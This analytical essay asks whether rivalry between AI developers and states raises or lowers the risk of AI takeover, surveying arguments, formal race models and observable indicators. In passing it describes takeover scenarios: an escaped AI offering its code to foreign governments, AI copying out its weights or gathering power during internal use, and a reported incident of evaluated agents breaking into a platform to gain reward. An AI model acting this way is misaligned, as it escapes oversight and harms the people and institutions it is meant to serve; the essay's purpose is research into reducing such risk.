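# Observable indicators of whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover

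## The question, and the arguments on each side

An AI takeover is an event in which an AI system, or a group of them, gains lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Researchers who worry about it are mostly concerned with misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A capable system of this kind has reason to gain resources and to prevent people from switching it off, even if it is hostile to no one, because both make almost any aim easier to reach. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

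The companies that build the most capable AI compete with one another, and so do the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Rivalry means competition in which each side loses if the other gets ahead, whether the sides are governments (interstate rivalry) or companies (commercial rivalry). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models interstate rivalry by setting a country's security equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's. At ψ = 0, a country's security depends only on its own capability. The larger ψ is, the more security a country loses with each gain by its opponent, and the more it gives up by pausing for safety while the opponent continues.

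The question is whether more rivalry makes AI takeover more or less likely, taking all its effects together. The net sign of this effect is positive if more rivalry raises the risk and negative if it lowers it. To find the sign directly, we would have to compare the probability of takeover in two worlds with the same science, companies and leaders that differ only in how intense rivalry is. Nobody can do this, because we can observe only one world. Watching that world over time does not solve the problem, because AI becomes both more dangerous and more worth competing for as it grows more capable. Danger and rivalry would therefore rise together even if rivalry had no effect on danger.

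Rivalry between companies may also raise the risk while rivalry between governments lowers it, or the reverse. In a 2023 essay for TIME, the AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out that for most people it may not matter much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal. A government that fears for its survival may not respond to a close competitor in the same way as a company that fears for its market share.

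Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name three dangers of rivalry in AI: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power inside the winning state that could end its democracy. Only loss of control is a takeover risk in itself. War matters here only to the extent that it makes a takeover more or less likely. Much writing against an AI race adds these harms together, so a reader can accept its conclusion and still be unsure whether a race makes takeover more likely.

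### Why rivalry might raise the risk

The most common argument is that racing leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with a case in which racing doubles the speed of development. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task.) Newer models then replace each generation twice as quickly, so safety researchers have half as long to work with systems at any given level of capability. They make less progress at each level, and therefore less in total by the time developers reach a dangerous one. A race also draws people and computing power away from safety research and into building stronger systems.

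Katzke and Futerman add that the assumption motivating the race, if true, makes losing control more likely. Those who want the United States to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The winning system would then have to outmatch the AI of rivals who were only slightly behind, which probably requires an extremely rapid jump in capability. Such a jump would also leave the least time for methods of control to catch up.

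Rivalry can also change how much risk a government will accept. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one and then either loses control of it or gains a decisive advantage. The United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Without a rival, the same 10 percent would be a reason to wait. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), the main proponents of an argument on the other side, also expect in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

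One objection to all this, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider, is that safety research may depend on progress at the frontier. Findings about weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need strong systems to study, and strong systems can do some of the safety research themselves. If so, slowing down AI would also slow down safety research, and a race would do less harm than it seems to. They reply that much safety work consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, and that this knowledge has little value to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. The reply is convincing for testing, but the objection still largely holds for research into how to build safe systems in the first place.

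Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a second doubt in 2024. He argued that the United States should race because a country well ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman answer that a close race leaves no time to spare for this. Both may be right, in which case what matters is how far the leader is ahead of its nearest competitor. If the argument about safety work is correct, safety testers should get less time with a new model when a competitor is close behind than when the developer has a comfortable lead.

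Rivalry may also increase secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research, and to keep the public from debating the risks. A laboratory that discovers a way its models deceive their testers would normally have good reason to warn others, but in a race the warning may also show rivals how the models work. Yet Rendall and colleagues also note that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence, which is a good reason to doubt their prediction. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. States might share AI safety knowledge in the same way and keep the rest secret, but the two are harder to separate, because a method that makes a model follow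 its instructions also makes it a better product. If secrecy is the main effect of rivalry, the two countries should exchange less safety information as relations worsen and more as they improve.

Delegation means handing a decision to a machine so that no person makes it or effectively reviews it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which would make it tempting to leave those decisions to machines. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launches, and suggest that states losing ground to a stronger rival might find such automation attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower, civilian version in which each company or agency relies on AI a little more because its competitors do, and power gradually passes to the machines. Eventually institutions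 no longer respond to people, even though every system does what its user intends.

Several states have given assurances that humans will keep control of nuclear launches, and Rendall and colleagues grant that machines could in some cases decide more rationally than people do. A more serious objection, where takeover is concerned, is that a drone that picks its own targets has no plans beyond its task, so an army could own a hundred thousand of them without coming closer to losing control of the country. Delegation matters for takeover when the machine is capable enough to use its authority for other ends, or when people can no longer take that authority back. If competition drives this kind of delegation, armed forces that face a close rival should hand over decisions earlier, and with less review, than forces of similar means that face none.

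The last argument on this side is that an escaped AI could exploit divisions between states. Lukas Gloor, in a 2016 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, imagined an AI that sends copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose, along with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. Few governments would accept such an offer if states trusted each other. Distrust could also delay warnings, because a government that admits it has lost control of a system reveals weakness to its opponent. But Rendall and colleagues also hold that humans could no more control a determined superintelligence than small children could control an adult. If so, a superintelligence would hardly need to exploit the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. The argument is strongest for weaker systems, which can bargain with governments but could not defeat them all. It implies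 that when an AI incident coincides with a crisis between two states, the state that has the incident will hide it and the other will try to take advantage of it.

### Why rivalry might lower the risk

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a state with superintelligence would have every other state at its mercy, and they expect rivals to act before that happens. A rival can disable a threatening project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, and a state that knows this has less reason to rush to build superintelligence. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They say this dynamic may soon exist between major powers, and that they are not advocating attacks. On this argument, rivalry lowers the risk of takeover because a state's rivals would also suffer if it lost control of a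 dangerous AI, so they have both the motive and the means to intervene.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assesses how probable this is by breaking the argument into three steps. For simplicity, it assumes the United States is in the lead.

1. China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
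3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. This figure is rough because Delaney treats the steps as largely independent. He notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard, so the second step depends partly on the third. The figure is also the probability of a delay, which lowers takeover risk only if researchers use the time well and the sabotage does not end in a war.

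Critics have mostly attacked the conditions that deterrence needs. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a threat of sabotage works only if there are clear red lines that each side can monitor, and the side making the threat is able and willing to carry it out. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the proposal weak on each of these counts. A nuclear strike is plain to everyone, but no single moment marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, so a state could add computing power in small steps and never give its rival an occasion to act. Delaney answers that vague lines can deter too. A Russian pilot near NATO airspace keeps some distance because he does not know exactly what would get him shot down. Small attacks early on would also show where the line is. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja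 (2025) reply by restating that capable states would probably threaten sabotage before a rival's lead became insurmountable, and they look to stabilising measures to keep the peace.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the hardest objection to answer, which is that a rival has to see recklessness to punish it. An intelligence service can judge the size of a foreign project by watching data centres, chip purchases and electricity use, but it is much harder to tell whether the developers are careful. Deterrence might therefore slow large projects rather than careless ones, and a small careless project could go unnoticed. If deterrence does work, we should see developers slow down, or hold a model back for longer testing, after a rival has shown that it is watching and is prepared to act.

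The second argument is that shared fear leads equally matched rivals to show restraint. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, a 2026 essay from the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies, bases this on nuclear history. States have used nuclear weapons only when one country had them. Once the Soviet Union reached parity, neither side dared to use them, and after the fright of the Cuban Missile Crisis the two negotiated treaties and supported international inspection. The essay estimates that China is seven months behind the United States in AI and treats this as parity. It argues that parity is good because no agreement on AI can work unless both powers take part.

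Katzke and Futerman offer a reason why such an agreement could hold. They think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other is holding back too, because even winning the race would be so dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. If they are right, an agreement could hold even if verification were far from perfect.

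But this is only an argument that rivals can restrain themselves. Rivalry lowers the overall risk only if they do so more than states with less to fear from each other would. The nuclear comparison has a similar gap, because it contrasts two equal powers with one dominant power, and two equal powers can be on good terms or bad. The timing is also a problem, since the restraint came after a near-disaster. African Futures and Innovation concedes that effective governance of AI may likewise come only after a major crisis, when it may be too late. If shared fear does produce restraint in time, the exchange of safety information and the number of limits that both sides accept should grow as the gap between them narrows, without a catastrophe to prompt it.

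Rivalry also gives developers a reason to secure their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Security that stops foreign spies from stealing the weights would also hinder an AI from copying itself out. But this security is not yet good enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching four or five will take more than a few months. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. When theft succeeds, rivalry has raised the risk of takeover instead of lowering it, because a second group of people, perhaps less careful, now runs the same system.

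Tight security and deterrence by sabotage also conflict. Delaney notes that those who favour deterrence should not want the highest level of security, since rivals need to be able to see into a project and damage it, so the two effects cannot both be at full strength. If the security argument holds, developers that face the most determined spies should also have the fewest cases of an AI escaping confinement.

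Finally, a world of rivals contains several advanced AI systems, whose developers don't want another side's system to win. Katzke and Futerman observe that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would have to overcome the other frontier systems and every plausible coalition of militaries and AI systems. This is harder for a single misaligned AI when the systems are more evenly matched. On the other hand, each additional developer adds another chance that something goes wrong. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Systems trained by similar methods may also share the same faults, which would make them bad at catching one another's failures. If the systems keep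 each other in check, one developer's AI should sometimes detect or stop the failure of another's, and the failures should differ between developers.

### From arguments to indicators

These expectations concern four observable things. The first is the testing window, the time safety testers have with a model before its developer releases it or uses it internally. The others are military delegation, the exchange of safety information between the United States and China, and the handling of AI incidents during crises between rivals.

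| Indicator | What to expect if rivalry raises the risk | What to expect if rivalry lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing windows | Shorter when a competitor is close | As long or longer when a competitor is close and watching |
| Military delegation | Earlier, and with less human review, in forces that face a close rival | Rivals keep grave decisions with people, and hold each other to it |
| Exchange of safety information | Dries up as relations harden | Continues or grows as the two sides draw level |
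| Incident handling in crises | States conceal their own incidents and exploit those of others | States warn each other, and outsiders help to catch failures |

An indicator is an observation whose probability depends on whether the net sign is positive or negative. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the sign is positive divided by its probability if the sign is negative.

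Odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts at even odds that rivalry raises the risk of AI takeover on net, and thinks testing windows would shorten when competitors draw close with a probability of 60 percent if it raises the risk and 20 percent if it lowers it. If the windows do shorten, the odds triple to 3 to 1, and their belief that rivalry raises the risk goes from 50 to 75 percent. If the windows stay as they were, the two probabilities are 40 and 80 percent, so the odds halve and the belief falls to about 33 percent.

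The example uses 20 percent since rivalry could shorten testing even in a world where it lowers the risk overall, because deterrence or shared fear outweighs the damage. Whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk depends on all its effects combined, so no single effect can determine the answer, and the ratio for each indicator is likely to be modest. If the observations are independent, their ratios can be multiplied together, and the number needed depends on how far each ratio is from one.

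If an observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is exactly one and the odds don't change, however frightening the observation is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of that incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident is a good reason to take misaligned AI more seriously. But incidents of this sort are about as probable with a positive sign as with a negative one, because training that rewards high scores can teach a system to break rules whether or not a competitor is close behind. Such incidents would bear on the question if they were more common at developers under heavier competitive pressure, or if the pressure changed what a developer did afterwards.

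Signs that a race is under way also don't help to decide between the two hypotheses, because both are about what rivalry does once it exists. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. Such evidence helps to measure how intense the rivalry is, but neither hypothesis makes a hostile speech or a chip sale more likely than the other does.

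## What formal models of AI races say to look for

To tell whether an observation is evidence that rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover, we need an account of how rivalry changes what developers do. Economists and philosophers have modeled this with several games in which a few developers choose how fast to move or how careful to be, each taking the others' choices into account. We can use these games to find which facts their results depend on, and those are the facts worth measuring. The results themselves aren't evidence about the world, because they follow from the games' assumptions.

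### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the argument that competitors cut corners. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

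A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capability and the leader's is 0.3 higher, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level of safety at least 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the second team gets at most s − 0.3 by overtaking and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s exceeds 0.3/e, so the leader sets s at that value. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Reducing enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

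Averaging over all possible gaps gives the overall risk. For n teams that know everyone's capability, and as long as μ is no larger than e, it is:

Risk of disaster = 1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, this is 1 − 1/3, or 67 percent. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for other cases give these risks, all with μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
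|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in every case, and more teams usually raise it too. The exception is a race in which skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

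Enmity in this model can come from how much the winner keeps as well as from hostility. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, let the teams promise to give part of an extremely large profit to good causes. Suppose they promise half, and each regards a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then acts like an enmity of 0.63, and the risk of disaster for two fully informed teams falls from 67 to 49 percent.

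However, we cannot use the model to determine whether rivalry raises or lowers risk overall, because its only source of danger is teams cutting corners to win. A team with no competitors would win at any level of safety, so it would choose total safety and there would be no disaster. Rivalry can therefore only do harm in the model. The model is more useful for predicting where that harm would appear, namely at a leader with a small lead and a great deal to lose.

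### When rivals race and when they hold back

Each team in that model chooses its level of safety once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Their game has four parts.

1. **Capability.** Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
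2. **Safety.** A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.
3. **Hazard.** There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
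4. **Profit.** A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

Fudenberg and Koh examine which patterns of behaviour are stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. If the hazard is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, racing is unstable and pacing, in which the firms hold back so that safety can keep up, is stable. For hazards in between, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

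The hazard at which pacing becomes possible is easy to derive when λ is constant above the threshold. Suppose both firms are at the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. If both pace, they advance at speed g and their profits grow at g(α − β), with no risk of disaster. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a disaster ends them at rate λ. A stream of profits is worth its current level divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate, and λ adds to the discount rate when both firms race.

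Value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Value of racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below this pacing cutoff, restraint cannot last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of racing by racing, whatever its rival does.

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10 per year, the pacing cutoff is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Profits grow by 10 percent a year under racing and 5 percent under pacing, so a 5 percent annual hazard cancels the extra growth from racing. Firms will race if they estimate the hazard at 3 percent and can pace if they estimate it at 6 percent.

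Racing stops being stable at a higher hazard, (1 − g)α. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can keep to the threshold for a short while, which avoids the hazard λ but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Its rival's progress harms it equally either way, so this cutoff does not depend on β.

A larger β means that each firm loses more when the other advances, which is one way to measure commercial rivalry. With g = 0.5 and α = 0.20, raising β changes only one of the two cutoffs:

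| | β = 0.10 | β = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing is possible from a hazard of | 5% a year | 2% a year |
| Racing is no longer stable above a hazard of | 10% a year | 10% a year |

At a hazard of 3 percent, the firms with the smaller β have to race, while the firms with the larger β could either race or hold back. Fiercer competition makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger, because firms that erode each other's profits gain less when both race, but it does not make them choose restraint. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by contrast, ψ works so that a country loses more by pausing the more its opponent's progress hurts it. The opponent there carries on regardless, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a slowdown by slowing down too. One strategy that sustains restraint is for both firms to hold back unless either one races, and then to race forever, a threat that a developer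 without rivals never faces.

Whether firms pace themselves also depends on where they start. If the frontier is already above the safety threshold, they have to pause and bear the hazard until safety catches up. By the paper's formulas, pausing is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 11 months, given the smaller β, a discount rate of 15 percent and a hazard of 6 percent a year. At a hazard of 7 percent, they would wait up to 20 months. If safety is further behind, both firms keep racing, even though they would have kept pace with safety if the frontier had started at the threshold.

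The last complication is the deployment lag, the time between when a developer has a capability internally and when outsiders can see it. During the lag a firm can race unnoticed, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lasting lead. When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. The lag matters most when firms have barely enough reason to pace. With the same numbers, the longest lag at which pacing lasts is about five months at a hazard of 5.2 percent and about two years at 6 percent.

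Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators follow research inside the companies. They assume that a hidden capability creates no danger until the firm deploys it. But a misaligned AI could start to escape or gather power while its developer is still using it internally, which would make a long lag more dangerous than they calculate.

### How much risk a race might add

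*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. The race covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and a company that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

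| | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power for capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 5.8% |

The common rule binds all three to the single research share that maximises their joint expected value. It nearly halts capability research, but the takeoff takes only about four times as long because computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the rule is not allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by more than a year, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

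The racing column consists entirely of assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also takes the example's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the probability to about 40 percent, and uses it to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. He assumes the 50 percent research share, the growth of computing power and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and adjusts the strength of the contest until racing companies choose that share. The model adds the column for the common rule and an account of why the two columns differ.

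That account turns on how much an extra month of delay has to reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, the month has to lower cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the takeoff) by 0.25 percent, which is the monthly discount rate r. For each of N racing companies the requirement is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ, the strength of the contest, is 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan sets π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, at one half. With three companies, the requirement is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

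The 0.75 percent is three times the discount rate because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates but gets the full benefit of finishing early. This would be true even if the three companies were on excellent terms. The 7.5 percent comes from the contest, in which one company's gain is another's loss, and only this contest is rivalry in the sense relevant here.

If Gan removes only the contest, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each company count all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the probability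 of catastrophe under racing is 25 percent instead of 75. Rivalry raises the risk in all these versions, but its share of the increase depends on how dangerous AI was assumed to be.

The probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of competitors, from 53 percent with two racing companies to 81 percent with four or five. Restraint by one company achieves little. If one of the three alone adopts the common rule's research share, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls to 57 percent.

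Racing also reduces the effect of extra safety effort. When every company in Gan's model raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the companies also follow a common rule. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

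All of this depends on delay being useful, which it may not be in Gan's model. He separates the danger of training a stronger model, which arises once per step forward, from the danger of having a powerful model in existence, which builds up each month. A slower takeoff gives safety researchers more time before each step but exposes people to each generation of models for longer. At racing speed, one more month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through better knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure.

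If safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only add exposure to risk, whatever the speed. Companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, and a rivalry that hurried everyone through the takeoff would make it safer. A short takeoff also favors speed, because Gan assumes the same total danger over fewer months. With a nine-month takeoff, the harm from exposure rises from 0.026 to 0.064 per month of delay, while the benefit of better knowledge hardly changes.

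### Whether a shared danger deters

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint more likely. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, even though disaster hits both sides in that model too.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 1, it works safely with a probability of 80 percent, and each of two players would lose 10 in a disaster. Whoever deploys first gets the prize V. Deploying first is then worth 0.8V − 2 − 1, where the 2 is the expected loss from disaster. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −2, because a disaster would hit both players. The expected loss is the same whoever deploys first, so a player goes first as soon as V exceeds 1.25. Yet deploying has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 3.75. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If each player would lose 20 instead of 10, players still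 deploy once V exceeds 1.25, but the region extends to 6.25.

Distrust of a rival's safety makes this worse. If a player believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 75 percent chance, the smallest prize that would make it deploy falls from 1.25 to 0.63. If a disaster would mean a loss of 20, that threshold falls to zero. The developer most worried about catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to deploy first.

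This result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy with equally little testing. Tan defends this assumption as a description of a race already under way. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and a severe enough disaster makes restraint stable. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms are already competing, and a high hazard still restrains them because each can expect the other to respond. Tan's conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because the models differ on whether a developer that slows down gets a slowdown in return. Outsiders can watch for whether this happens.

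Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to states. Each of two states either pauses the development of superintelligence, which removes the danger, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The cost of losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything:

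| Uncertainty about what superintelligence requires | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Moderate (0.2) | C of at least 0.76 | C of at least 2.2 |

The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described lies between the two thresholds in each row. In that range, a pause holds only if each state believes the other is pausing too. Uncertainty lowers both thresholds because neither state can be sure of winning by sprinting.

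The result changes when one state is ahead. With low uncertainty and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader pauses once C reaches about 1.4, even if its rival is racing. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused. At a cost between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard cuts corners on safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that laggards take more risks, although its players risked only their own payoffs.

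The gap between competitors can affect safety in two ways. Armstrong and colleagues predict that a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Roussel and colleagues predict that a large lead makes the leader careful and the laggard reckless. An industry-wide average could hide both effects, so anyone testing them has to record which developer was ahead.

### What rivals know about each other

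In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capabilities raises the risk, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, hiding a capability raises it. The two results concern different kinds of information. In the first model, teams learn how capable everyone is and then choose only once, so a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by taking fewer precautions. In the second, each firm sees what the other is doing while there is still time to respond.

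In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the second kind more closely. In their model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite ceiling. If each learns of the other's stop slowly enough, a firm that stops can be left behind for a long time before its rival notices, so there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

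Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop first, so both may wait. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

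Other models add to this without settling it. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would favour a moratorium, in line with Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) look at races where waiting lets a developer learn more. In Gan's model, if each company immediately publishes everything it discovers about capabilities, none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, which would restore part of the competition.

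Indicators should separate news about a rival's capability from news about its restraint. A developer may shorten safety testing after a leaked test score shows that a rival is close, but lengthen it after proof that the rival has delayed a release. A study that counted both as "transparency" could find no effect even if each had a strong one, because the two could cancel out.

### Rivals compared with a single developer

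Most of these models were built to show when rivals restrain themselves. They don't establish whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover overall, because a developer without rivals might show more or less restraint.

*Racing to Ruin* compares two rivals with a single firm whose competitor is stuck at the starting line. The rivals never stop earlier than the single firm, and they may go much further. In one example, firms compete for shares of a prize and the hazard rises as they advance. With the paper's illustrative values, the single firm stops after about 1.9 units of development, and the rivals stop between 1.9 and 3.5. The chance of disaster along the way is about 44 percent for the single firm and up to 78 percent for the rivals. Gan's model is consistent with this, because when N is 1 there is no contest and the lone company behaves as it would under the common rule.

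*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows how rivalry can instead lower the risk. Without a rival, a firm's profits grow at α when it races and at gα when it paces. By the same arithmetic as before, it races whenever the hazard is below (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5 and α = 0.20, a single firm would race at any hazard under 10 percent a year, while two rivals with a β of 0.10 could pace at 5 percent or above. At a hazard of 6 percent, rivalry would therefore lower the risk if the two firms coordinated. Otherwise, they would race as the single firm would.

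The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how a competitor affects the value of getting ahead. In a contest for a prize, a close rival makes each month of progress more valuable. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits without making the firm's own progress more valuable, and two firms racing side by side cancel out part of each other's gains.

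A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive military advantage is in a contest. A company may be too, if its customers would all switch to the best model. Competition is less like a contest when companies sell nearly identical products and compete mainly on price. This is one reason interstate and commercial rivalry could affect the risk of AI takeover in opposite directions.

None of these models includes states sabotaging their rivals' projects, one developer's AI catching the failures of another's, or stronger defences against theft. These are the main ways rivalry was supposed to lower the risk of takeover, so a finding in these models that rivalry raises the risk is weaker evidence than it looks.

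### The quantities that decide the sign

The models still narrow down what to measure. Five quantities do most of the work in them.

| Quantity | Why the sign depends on it | What outsiders could measure |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard that leaders perceive | Rivals restrain themselves only above some level of perceived danger, and only if they expect a response | Risk estimates by executives and officials, and decisions that changed because of them |
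| Whether losses are shared | A loss that waiting would avoid deters; a loss that comes anyway may not | Who would bear the damage, including legal liability |
| The gap between competitors | A small gap tempts the leader to cut corners, a large one the laggard | Months between comparable models, and testing time at each developer |
| The deployment lag | A long lag lets a developer race unseen | Time from first internal use to release or disclosure |
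| The speed of safety progress | Fast progress makes holding back cheap; without progress, delay can add risk | How long known failures persist as models become more capable |

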